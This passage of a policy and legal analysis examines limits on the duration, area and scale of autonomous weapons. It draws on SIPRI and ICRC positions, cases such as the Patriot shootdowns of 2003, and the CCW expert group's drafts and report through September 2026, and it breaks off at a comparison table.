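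Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. On their reading, the legal judgement falls at a moment when a person is making a decision. The attack also lasts as long as the weapon is on, so a user who wants a shorter attack has to set a shorter duration.

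Their measures fall into three groups. One group restricts the weapon itself. It limits the types of target the weapon may strike, how long and where it may operate, and the type and number of munitions it may release. It also includes fail-safes that make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or exceeds its limits.

Another type of limit applies to the weapon's surroundings. A navy, for example, can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio. Fences and signs around minefields are another example, although Boulanin and colleagues say they ultimately failed to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines.

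The remaining family concerns how people supervise the weapon. Supervisors need a current picture of the area, a working link, and enough time to veto a strike or switch the weapon off. If they merely rubber-stamp the machine's choices, the report counts the weapon as effectively autonomous, whatever its manual says. It also cites a staffing formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

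people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Two drones with one payload each would need five people. That would cancel much of the saving in staff that makes autonomy attractive.

The families can partly compensate for one another. If an enemy jams the link and makes supervision impossible, the weapon needs a narrower target profile and a reliable fail-safe. A weapon that must run for a long time needs a smaller area, tighter limits on targets and more control over who can enter the area. Somebody must also keep checking a target whose legal status can change, such as a bridge, but need not keep checking a warship.

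Experts at the workshop disagreed about why these measures are necessary. Some saw them as a response to immature technology and thought better weapons would one day make them unnecessary. Others held that the law requires human judgement about each context, however good the weapon becomes. Both groups accepted all three families of measures as a minimum for now, so a state can adopt limits without first deciding which view is right.

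The report gives no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, and it says a single combination of limits is unlikely to suit every situation. The lack of figures is a serious weakness compared with the 30-day and 120-day limits for mines, which can be tested. But it probably reflects a real difficulty, since a duration that is safe at sea would be reckless in a town. In 2021 the ICRC turned the list into recommendations for a treaty.

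### Ship guns, the Harpy and the Patriot

Weapons already in service combine these measures in very different ways.

| Weapon | Target profile | Duration and area | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun | Objects that fly at the ship like missiles | While the crew leaves it in automatic mode, close to the ship | A crew on board can stop it |
| Harpy loitering munition | Radar signals | About two and a half hours, over a wide area | None after launch |
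| Patriot batteries, Iraq war, 2003 | Missiles and aircraft | Round the clock for weeks, over busy airspace | A crew with about a minute to decide |

Even Phalanx, which has a narrow target profile and covers a small area, can hit the wrong thing. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse enemy missiles, and some rounds struck the Missouri.

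The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that detects radar signals and dives into their source. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compares it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar. HARM flies for only a few minutes, so a pilot needs to know of a particular radar before firing. The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, so its user needs to know only that there may be radars in the area. The two weapons have similar target profiles, and the difference in duration and area largely determines whether a person or the machine chooses the target. The Harpy illustrates a more general point in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), that the context and limits of a system's use are usually a better guide than the system itself to whether that use is permissible.

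Radar is a fairly good target profile, since most of the radars that a Harpy recognises are military. But the drone cannot detect whether a radar stands in an empty field or beside a clinic, and nobody can call it off. The Harpy and mines are both exceptions to Boulanin and colleagues' claim that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision. Their own report describes mines as impossible to supervise.

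Human operators supervised the Patriot, an American air-defence system, but in 2003 it still shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot crew destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system's classification criteria covered anti-radar missiles from around the world, including many that Iraq was unlikely to have. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. By Scharre's account, the system had registered a missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers to stand ready, and the system, which was still in automatic mode, fired.

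The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. If each flight had passed a Patriot once, and the system had mistaken only one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Many flights actually passed several batteries, which created more chances for a mistake.

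The crews were poorly placed to catch such errors, partly because the army had trained them to trust the software. According to John Hawley, an army specialist whom Boulanin and colleagues cite, the commander in charge of the Patriots asked how to establish vigilance through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People pay less attention to a machine that is usually right, and they struggle to work out what is happening when they suddenly have to intervene. Operators can also trust a system too little, which Boulanin and colleagues say is why the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988.

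A short time limit would not have solved the Patriot's problem, because Iraq could launch a missile at any hour and batteries that switched off would have left troops undefended. Matching the target profile to Iraq's actual weapons would probably have helped more, as would keeping the launchers out of automatic mode when few missiles were coming. An ICRC legal adviser suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armies may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. That seems sensible for a drone searching a valley, but working at human speed is much harder for a battery facing a missile that will land within minutes.

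### Control or command

Hepworth and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about speed and supervision. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and they argue that this conflicts with autonomy because it makes little sense to build a machine that can act alone and then require someone to watch it. Constant supervision also gives up the machine's speed advantage and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam.

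They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on the way many Western armies direct their soldiers. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risks. Subordinates decide how to achieve that result, but the commander stays responsible. The phrase comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who compared a commander's instructions to the directives patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

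This is a fair objection to relying on supervision alone, and the Patriot shootdowns support it, but it is a weaker objection to control in general. Boulanin and colleagues describe a school of thought on which control and autonomy coexist, because a person who fixes the target, the time and the area has already decided much of what the machine will do. Hepworth and colleagues rely on such limits themselves. In their main illustration, a fictional robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander sets an operating limit by ordering it to report back if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time. Article 36 had already argued in 2013, however, that a person who only sets parameters does not exercise enough control.

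The two approaches differ when a machine reaches a limit and cannot contact anyone. In the story, a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of it partway through and approves. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon in the same position would have to terminate its engagement. Carrying on seems right for an ambulance, because stopping could kill the patient. A drone hunting vehicles may kill a bystander if it carries on, whereas stopping usually means only that the army misses a target.

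## 2021 to 2025: the Red Cross case for limiting duration, area and scale

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May 2021 it called for treaty rules. In a new position with a background paper, the ICRC (2021) recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others.

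### Two bans and four restrictions

One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover weapons that people design or use to attack human beings. For every remaining autonomous weapon, the ICRC wants a combination of four kinds of restriction:

- limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships
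- limits on duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- limits on the situations of use, for example to places with no civilians or civilian objects
- requirements that people can supervise the weapon effectively and switch it off in time.

Armies already followed most of these restrictions. They generally used weapons in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many of the weapons could not move. The ICRC worried that development was heading towards mobile weapons that search wider areas for longer, carry out more strikes and operate in towns. It also pointed out that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could turn many remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones.

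The restrictions would remove some of the military advantages of autonomous weapons. According to the background paper, supporters value the weapons for their speed, for closing off an area without posting soldiers there, for continuing an attack when the enemy jams communications, and for letting a few people operate many weapons. Limits on duration would make it harder to close off an area, which usually takes a long time, and limits on scale would restrict how many weapons a few people could operate.

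Campaigners welcomed the proposal's structure as much as its content. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* noted that a French defence ethics committee had also divided autonomous weapons into those that were unacceptable and those that needed regulation. Article 36 hoped that a shared structure would help governments that had spent years failing to engage with each other's arguments.

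The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) suggested treaty wording on measures to protect civilians. These would include limits on where, when and in what situations a weapon operates, and on how many times it may engage a target. If the user could not switch the weapon off in time, it would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a back-up that stops it working once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC took the wording for this back-up from the 1996 protocol on mines, but did not copy the protocol's 30-day and 120-day figures or propose any of its own.

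### The argument from advance judgement

The 2025 position paper makes the fullest legal argument for the limits, starting from what the user does not know. Suppose a commander launches a drone to search farmland for a type of self-propelled gun, a tracked vehicle that carries artillery. The commander knows what the drone's sensors will look for, but not which vehicle will trigger a strike, when or where it will happen, or who will be nearby.

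The law requires a person to judge whether each attack is lawful. The ICRC accepts that machines may do technical work, such as measuring a shape and comparing it with a stored pattern. But it holds that a human must determine whether an object is a military objective, and whether the technical process is good enough for the attack to be lawful. It also rejects describing the weapon as making a "decision", because the person who launches it has decided to attack.

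In the ICRC's view, the person who activates an autonomous weapon can judge its strikes only beforehand, because the weapon then chooses its targets without anyone's help. A supervisor with an off switch helps an army meet its separate duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but the commander must still judge the attack before starting it, rather than hope that somebody will stop it in time.

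The commander cannot tell which of the possible strikes will happen, so the judgement has to cover all of them, across the whole area and period of operation. Nobody can judge an unlimited number of possible strikes. The ICRC concludes that a commander can make this judgement only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, which keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The commander also needs to understand how the weapon works. The ICRC compares this with a pilot dropping a laser-guided bomb, who cannot judge whether a smoke screen will send it astray without knowing how the guidance works. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon has to know whether darkness, bad weather or enemy deception will change what the sensors detect. In the ICRC's view, a user who activates a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is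 carrying out an indiscriminate attack, which violates existing law.

This argument makes a good case for keeping the possible outcomes few, but it does not show that every weapon needs tight limits on all three of duration, area and scale. A crew can reasonably leave a ship's anti-missile gun on for a long time at sea, and the ICRC seems to allow for this by asking for a combination of limits.

### What counts as one attack

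The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly apply to "attacks". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. It does not specify when an attack begins or ends, which matters far more for a weapon that runs all day than for a rifle shot.

The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, and it treats each attack as starting when the weapon is activated. Suppose a commander activates the drone at nine in the morning, and it destroys guns at ten, one and five. On this view, the drone has carried out three attacks, which all began at nine and lasted one, four and eight hours.

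Counting the strikes separately prevents a commander from approving a day of violence as a single attack. Treating them all as starting at activation means the legal duties apply when a person is making a decision, as Boulanin and colleagues had argued in 2020. The ICRC also cites the 1996 mines protocol, which applies similar rules from when soldiers place a mine, not from when somebody steps on it.

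SIPRI (2021) likewise finds that activating an autonomous weapon is the closest equivalent to placing a mine, except possibly when the user activates it far from the area where it will start searching. The United States, however, argued in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. If so, some duties that apply to attacks might begin only when the weapon is already searching by itself.

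Counting a whole mission as one attack could also change whether the expected civilian harm looks excessive. For example, suppose a commander expects a day-long mission to destroy five guns on empty hillsides and one supply truck beside a clinic, and expects the strike on the truck to kill eight civilians. Eight deaths are probably excessive for a truck. If the mission is a single attack, however, the commander may weigh them against all five guns and the truck, and they may no longer look excessive, because the military gain from the hillside strikes would help justify the strike beside the clinic.

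Several states, including the United Kingdom, France and the United States, maintain that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this if the attack is a finite event and the strikes belong together. Drones that hunt the radars of one air-defence system during a coordinated assault can meet these conditions, but if drones strike unconnected targets as they find them, the commander has to weigh each strike separately. An older rule also prohibits treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective.

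In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2024) points out that if every shot is a separate attack, autonomous weapons become impossible to use lawfully, while if every activation is one attack, the law permits a great deal of unsupervised violence. As a middle course, Kwik would group strikes by how close together they are in time and space. The Asser Institute (2024), the Dutch research centre where Kwik works, gives the example of a commander who activates a weapon against a tank platoon at noon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander sends it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

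That makes two attacks counting by activation, eight by target and thirteen by shot. Kwik's answer is five. The institute does not explain why, but presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks were together, and the four tanks on different routes count as one each.

Kwik treats limits on duration and area as partly built into the meaning of "attack". If two strikes are too far apart to belong to the same attack, the commander has to verify the target and assess proportionality again before the second. Article 36 (2015) had told diplomats in Geneva much the same. The argument is attractive because it does not require a new treaty. But the right distance depends on context, so two armies could apply the test in good faith and reach very different limits.

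### Can anyone verify a target in advance?

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, makes the most direct challenge to the ICRC's timing. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack, not to a class of objects. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the sensor has just detected a rocket launcher or a lorry. When the commander activates the weapon, there is no particular object to check yet, so nobody can complete the verification at that point.

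Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, legally classifying the target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the other three tasks concerned. With the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar, people do the legal classification before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are targets. The drone then does much of the rest, including the final confirmation.

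This leaves the ICRC with an awkward choice. If machines may never do any part of a legal assessment, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. If they may do some of it, the judgement at activation is not all that the law requires. Sari takes the second view, and argues that people must verify targets themselves where this is feasible and they would do it more reliably, other things being equal. Where human checks would burden the army far more than they would protect civilians, Sari would let a machine do all of the verifying if it does so well enough.

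Sari seems right that something is always left for the machine to confirm, but limits on duration and area remain useful on Sari's account because they make the machine's share of the checking easier. If enemy warships are the only objects in an area that could match the target profile, then judging the class at activation is almost the same as judging each ship. The difference between the two judgements grows as the area expands, time passes and other things begin to match. Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether armies could drop the limits if the machines became good enough. Sari's reasoning suggests that they sometimes could, whereas the ICRC wants the limits in a treaty however good the machines are.

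### How the risk grows with area and time

The ICRC requires the user to "ensure" that every possible strike is lawful, but no weapon offers certainty, and elsewhere it asks for a reasonable degree of certainty. So the user has to keep the probability of a wrongful strike low. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not the ICRC's, shows how duration and area affect it:

wrongful strikes expected = r × A × T × p

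Here r is the number of wrong objects, those that match the target profile but are not lawful targets, that appear per square kilometre per hour. A is the area in square kilometres, T is the duration in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon strikes a wrong object when one appears. Suppose r is 0.02, so one wrong object appears in each square kilometre every 50 hours, and p is 0.1.

| Mission | Wrong objects that appear | Wrongful strikes expected |
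|---|---|---|
| 25 square kilometres for 2 hours | 1 | 0.1 |
| 400 square kilometres for 24 hours | 192 | 19.2 |

The weapon and the countryside are the same in both missions. The second mission covers 16 times the area and lasts 12 times as long, so the expected number of wrongful strikes is 192 times as high. If the mistakes are independent, the first mission has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful strike. In the second, at least one is practically certain, so a commander could not honestly say when activating the weapon that every strike would be lawful.

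A cap of two strikes would change almost nothing in the short mission, where the chance of more than two wrongful strikes was already only about 1 in 6,500. In the long mission, it would cut the expected number of wrongful strikes from 19.2 to about 2 if the area contained no lawful targets, and to about 1 if the weapon would strike lawful and wrong objects equally often. That is still at least ten times as many as in the short mission. The cap would also act as a rough time limit, because with no lawful targets in the area, the weapon would use up both strikes in two and a half hours on average.

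The formula assumes that the weapon watches the whole area all the time, which one drone could not do over 400 square kilometres, so p would probably be lower there. It counts strikes rather than deaths, so hitting a full bus counts the same as hitting an empty van. It also leaves out civilians killed because they are near a lawful target.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful too. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, imagined a weapon whose sensors mistake civilian buses for troop transports, so that it starts striking all the buses over a wide area and the user cannot stop it. A weapon that misidentifies one bus will probably misidentify the next. The average number of wrongful strikes over many missions could be the same as if mistakes were independent, but the strikes would be clustered, with many missions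 passing without incident and a few turning into massacres. A cap on strikes is most valuable when mistakes cluster in this way.

The most important assumption is that r stays constant. The commander estimates r from what people know at activation, and that information gets older every hour. If fighting nearby drives families onto the roads and r doubles every six hours, the short mission produces about 0.11 wrongful strikes, hardly more than before, because it ends before much has changed. The long mission produces about 104 instead of 19.2. When r keeps rising, doubling the duration more than doubles the expected number of mistakes, which is a reason to limit duration especially tightly where circumstances are changing. r may also fall, for example if traffic thins out at night. A larger area has a related problem, because the commander usually knows less about its far end.

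### A bus that carried soldiers an hour ago

Limits on duration and area reduce the number of chances for a mistake, but they do not make it easier to tell whether a given target is military. Suppose an army requisitions a city bus to take soldiers to the front. The bus is a military objective while it carries them. An hour later it is back on its normal route with civilians on board, and it has the same shape, heat and speed. A weapon with a two-hour limit could still destroy it, and even a ten-minute limit would not help if the soldiers got off after five.

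The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets, military radars and warships. The law also allows attacks on objects that become military through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel where troops are temporarily staying. For these objects, the attacker has to know what the enemy is doing or intends to do, and no sensor pattern reliably shows this. Objects that are military by nature also look less like civilian ones. A weapon that recognises the sonar signature of a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that recognises utility trucks used by soldiers may well attack the trucks of families fleeing the fighting.

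Restricting targets lowers r in the formula. Keeping the weapon away from civilians also lowers r, and it protects the bystanders the formula leaves out. Cities are especially difficult because the attacker must also consider indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital when a strike damages the power supply. Sari mentions that programming the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians could also protect bystanders, but acknowledges that this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. It would also work only if the weapon detected the civilians.

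An area limit can make things worse if an army misuses it. SIPRI reports that some states presume that anyone or anything inside a defined zone of heavy fighting, sometimes called a kill box, is a legitimate target. Other states and campaigners reject this view. For an army that accepts it, a boundary makes everything inside a presumed target instead of restricting the weapon to places where targets are easy to identify.

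People are even harder to classify than buses. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who plans to sell them remains protected from attack, but one taking them to the enemy does not, and the two may look identical to a sensor. Surrender is also ambiguous. Some states interpret a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk, and a soldier putting down a rifle can resemble one about to fire it. Large numbers of such weapons could be expected to strike many soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering, which the ICRC warns might violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

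The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, so it asks for a ban instead of a shorter time limit. It also argues on ethical grounds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. This argument would still apply even if the sensors were perfect.

### Weapons that learn, and swarms

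The advance judgement also depends on the weapon staying the same. If its software continues to learn after activation, it may start to strike things that the commander had no reason to expect. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful even without a new treaty. It also points out that states must repeat the legal review of a weapon when a change in its functioning affects how it selects or engages targets. An army could hardly repeat that review during a mission.

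Swarms raise a similar difficulty because their weapons respond to one another, and the group may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single member. According to the ICRC, a commander could predict a swarm only through probability distributions for the conditions it is likely to meet. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that this would let the commander anticipate and limit the swarm's effects as the law requires.

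That reasoning is sound for weapons that learn during a mission, but it goes too far if it rules out relying on probabilities in general. Artillery crews also rely on probabilities, because shells scatter around the point they aim at, and nobody thinks this alone makes artillery unlawful. The relevant test is whether the army knows the probabilities and whether they still apply where it uses the weapon. An artillery crew can look up how widely its shells scatter, but a commander has no such data when a swarm meets an enemy countermeasure for the first time.

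The ICRC's 2025 paper also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be too unpredictable, without clearly separating systems that keep learning after activation from those that are trained beforehand and then frozen. A frozen system trained to recognise tanks may still be opaque, because nobody can fully explain why it classified one object as a tank and another as a tractor, but an army can test it many times and measure how often it is wrong. A ban on learning after activation would be fairly easy to define, while a ban on everything that is hard to explain could cover much of what armies are now developing.

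Limits on duration and area might contain this problem, but they do not solve it. A weapon has less time to learn something dangerous in ten minutes than in a week, but the commander cannot tell from a short limit how likely a mistake is in that time. This is presumably why the ICRC asks for a ban on unpredictable weapons as well as tighter limits.

### Does existing law already suffice?

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that the law of war already covers them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore important aspects of how militaries develop and use them. An indiscriminate attack with such a weapon is already illegal, and a treaty that repeats this would add nothing.

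The ICRC partly agrees. It bases its argument on existing law and believes that a rigorous legal review should already lead armies to adopt many of the limits. But it says that existing law does not answer every question, and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. SIPRI (2023) describes one such disagreement, over the rule that an attack must be directed at a specific military objective. Some argue that a class of targets, such as all tanks of a certain type, meets this requirement, which would allow a drone to roam widely in search of tanks. Others argue that an attack with an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target, which would rule out most drones of that kind.

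Two governments could therefore both promise to obey the law and still set very different limits. National legal reviews would not make those limits match, because each government applies its own reading of the law. Article 36 complained in 2015 that few states carried out such reviews, and that the reviews lacked transparency and a common standard.

This seems a good reason for a treaty, but it also makes one harder to negotiate. The ICRC presents the limits largely as clarifying duties states already have. A government that reads the law more permissively would see them as new restrictions and would have little reason to accept them without getting something in return.

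### Could precise weapons spare civilians?

Some supporters argue that autonomous weapons could be more precise than the alternatives, or comply with the law better than people do. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they make mistakes. If a machine made fewer mistakes, limiting its use might lead to more civilian deaths.

The ICRC replies that people are responsible for an attack whether or not the weapon is autonomous, so the proper comparison is between people who use ordinary weapons against targets they have chosen and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. The second group knows less about what it will hit, so the ICRC holds that autonomy makes targeting less precise. It adds that armies can still put better sensors and guidance into weapons that a person aims.

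The reply corrects the comparison but does not show which method goes wrong more often. Knowing less about the target is a disadvantage, but good sensors might outweigh it, and one would have to measure both error rates to find out. The ICRC says flatly that autonomous weapons make the problem worse, but gives no such measurements. In the formula, a sensor that cuts p from 0.1 to 0.01 would allow ten times the area or duration for the same number of wrongful strikes. The objection therefore supports adjusting the limits to the quality of the weapon, but not removing them, because a small p multiplied by a large enough area and duration still produces many wrongful strikes.

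The law also requires attackers to compare their options before each attack. The ICRC believes that the rules on precautions may oblige a commander to use another feasible weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike or let the army warn civilians first. The same reasoning might sometimes favour an autonomous weapon, if it would harm the fewest civilians.

### No number of hours or kilometres

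The ICRC did not specify a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes in 2021, in its suggested treaty wording of 2024 or in the 2025 paper. This is sensible because the risk also depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose a navy uses a weapon far from shipping lanes, where wrong objects appear a thousand times less often than in the earlier example. Over 400 square kilometres and 24 hours, the formula gives about 0.02 wrongful strikes, a fifth of the figure for the two-hour mission on land. A treaty with a two-hour limit everywhere would rule out this safer mission while still permitting the one on land.

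States seem to have reached the same view about area. SIPRI found broad acceptance that each case has to be judged separately, based on the surroundings, the presence of civilians and what the weapon's sensors can detect. On duration, the dominant view was that the legal assessment has to be made closer to the strike when the situation is more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. But in 2021 states had not yet set out detailed positions on how far ahead a commander may make the assessment or how long it stays valid.

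The ICRC's limits are hard to enforce because they don't specify numbers. Under its approach, a three-day mission is lawful only if the commander could judge every possible strike in advance. To check this, an outsider would need to know what information the commander had at the time.

States could perhaps set figures for narrow cases, such as the longest time a loitering munition may search over land without a new human decision, and leave the other cases to commanders. The ICRC has not proposed this. In 2021 it said it looked forward to discussing with states exactly what its proposed bans and restrictions would cover.

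## 2022 to November 2026: what states agreed, and what happened in war

States accepted the ICRC's limits in a weak form in May 2023. The CCW's group of experts, which had produced only a thin report the year before, agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Each government could decide for itself when a limit was necessary. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running guide to the talks, highlights the same limits. Over the next three years the experts tried to make the 2023 wording firmer, while the war in Ukraine gave armies reasons to want weapons that nobody can call back.

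### The December 2025 draft

In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The vague wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that did not. Automated Decision Research, the research team of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that the expert group's Dutch chair led the work from 2024 using a "rolling text", revised from session to session.

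The 18 December 2025 version of the experts' group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers operating limits in some detail. The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners would have written "meaningful human control". Paragraph 7 lists five measures through which states "should ensure" this judgement and control. The first is a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations, and the other four concern operating limits.

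Under 7B, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the scale of the operation. The draft uses "scale" to cover the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope, and the number of engagements the weapons can undertake autonomously. The number of engagements is more precise than anything in the 2023 sentence, where "scale" could have meant the number of drones, strikes or explosives. But the draft does not settle whether to count engagements for each weapon or for the whole operation. An army that launches a hundred drones, each able to strike once, could report a limit of one or of a hundred.

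Under paragraph 7C, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Without such a rule, a drone that had found nothing could override its other limits by extending its own search.

7D calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" a mechanism for it to destroy or neutralise itself. The "and/or" permits a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, as long as it can destroy or neutralise itself. The 1996 mines protocol gave figures for how often self-destruction may fail, but this draft gives none.

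Finally, 7E would limit operation to "a defined perimeter" and restrict use to military objects. This means there should always be a boundary, whereas under 7B geographical scope is one of several things an army may restrict.

The draft says only that states "should" adopt these measures, but its prohibitions are stronger. For example, it prohibits using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as international humanitarian law requires. A commander must therefore be able to foresee and contain the effects, and limits on time and area are recommended ways of doing so. Paragraph 8 adds that states must take the measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons, but a government that considered a time limit and rejected it could argue that it had complied. The experts had also agreed to the text only provisionally, and no part of it was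 final until all of it was.

### What changed between June and September 2026

The chair circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft final report on 7 July. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written that August, the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but said that two gaps "significantly undermine" it. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

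The second gap reduces what the remaining limits can achieve, because a shorter mission does not help a weapon tell a bus carrying soldiers from the same bus carrying civilians.

The ICRC did not list duration or area among the losses. It asked states to keep the detail of four measures, (a) to (d), in what was now paragraph 36. The December draft had five measures, and the ICRC says the missing restriction came from the fifth, 7E. The defined perimeter was in the same sentence as that restriction, so it was probably removed too. Geographical scope would then remain only as one of the things to restrict under the old 7B.

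When the experts' last session opened on 31 August, the chair told them that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026). On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. It omitted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward, according to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026).

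The limits on duration, area and scale seem to have stayed in the text through the week. On 3 September the chair said that part of paragraph 37, on human control, essentially followed the language of the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. The chair then turned to 37(d), where the word "material" was meant to remove an ambiguity. Paragraph 37(d) looks like the rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters. In December that rule came straight after the limits, so the part that followed the 2023 report was probably the limits. The next day, hours before the experts adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate discussed mission parameters as paragraph 36(d), so paragraph 37 had apparently become 36 with its list in the same order. It is less clear from the debate whether the phrase about the number of engagements also stayed in.

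Paragraph 36 probably still used "should". Türkiye's list of six paragraphs that used "must" did not include it, although the delegate said the list was incomplete. The United States had also asked the group to state existing law accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not law, which would have made it difficult to present a time limit as a legal duty.

The experts adopted their report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) counted 128 countries, but consensus in the CCW means only that no country objected. France's delegate had reminded the meeting that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one.

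Türkiye went further in a statement for the record (United Nations transcript, 4 September). It said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing international humanitarian law, and did not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as describing duties that each state already has under the treaties it has joined. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement. This reading is compatible with operating limits, since a commander who sets them in advance is exercising control without constant supervision, but it gives nobody legal grounds to complain if the commander sets none.

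### Which weapons the limits cover

A state can also avoid the limits if its weapon falls outside the definition. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the adopted definition in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition, in paragraph 25, covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without a human operator intervening.

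Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, that is, to have a meaningful link to the weapon. Sari thinks the new wording could include a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, software elsewhere checks it and the nearest weapon fires. The components can change from one strike to the next. An area limit is harder to apply to such a network, because the drone that fires may stay inside the boundary while acting on data from a sensor far outside it.

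The definition seems narrower in another respect. Before the adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attack's planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they choose only a category and let the system decide which objects to strike, the system still counts as autonomous. So a drone sent against one identified tank column may fall outside the definition even if it chooses which tank to hit.

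That is reasonable while the column stays together on an empty road. If the column scatters through a town, the drone has to identify which vehicles were part of it, and the commander's original choice provides much less protection.

### A treaty text and a political pledge

At the experts' session in September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to do so, according to Automated Decision Research. Many of them wanted a new CCW protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

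The United States had already launched the main non-binding alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. More than fifty governments have since endorsed it. They pledge, among other things, to give military AI explicit and well-defined uses, to test it, and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The table compares the declaration with the December draft and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

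| Text | Duration | Area | Scale | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
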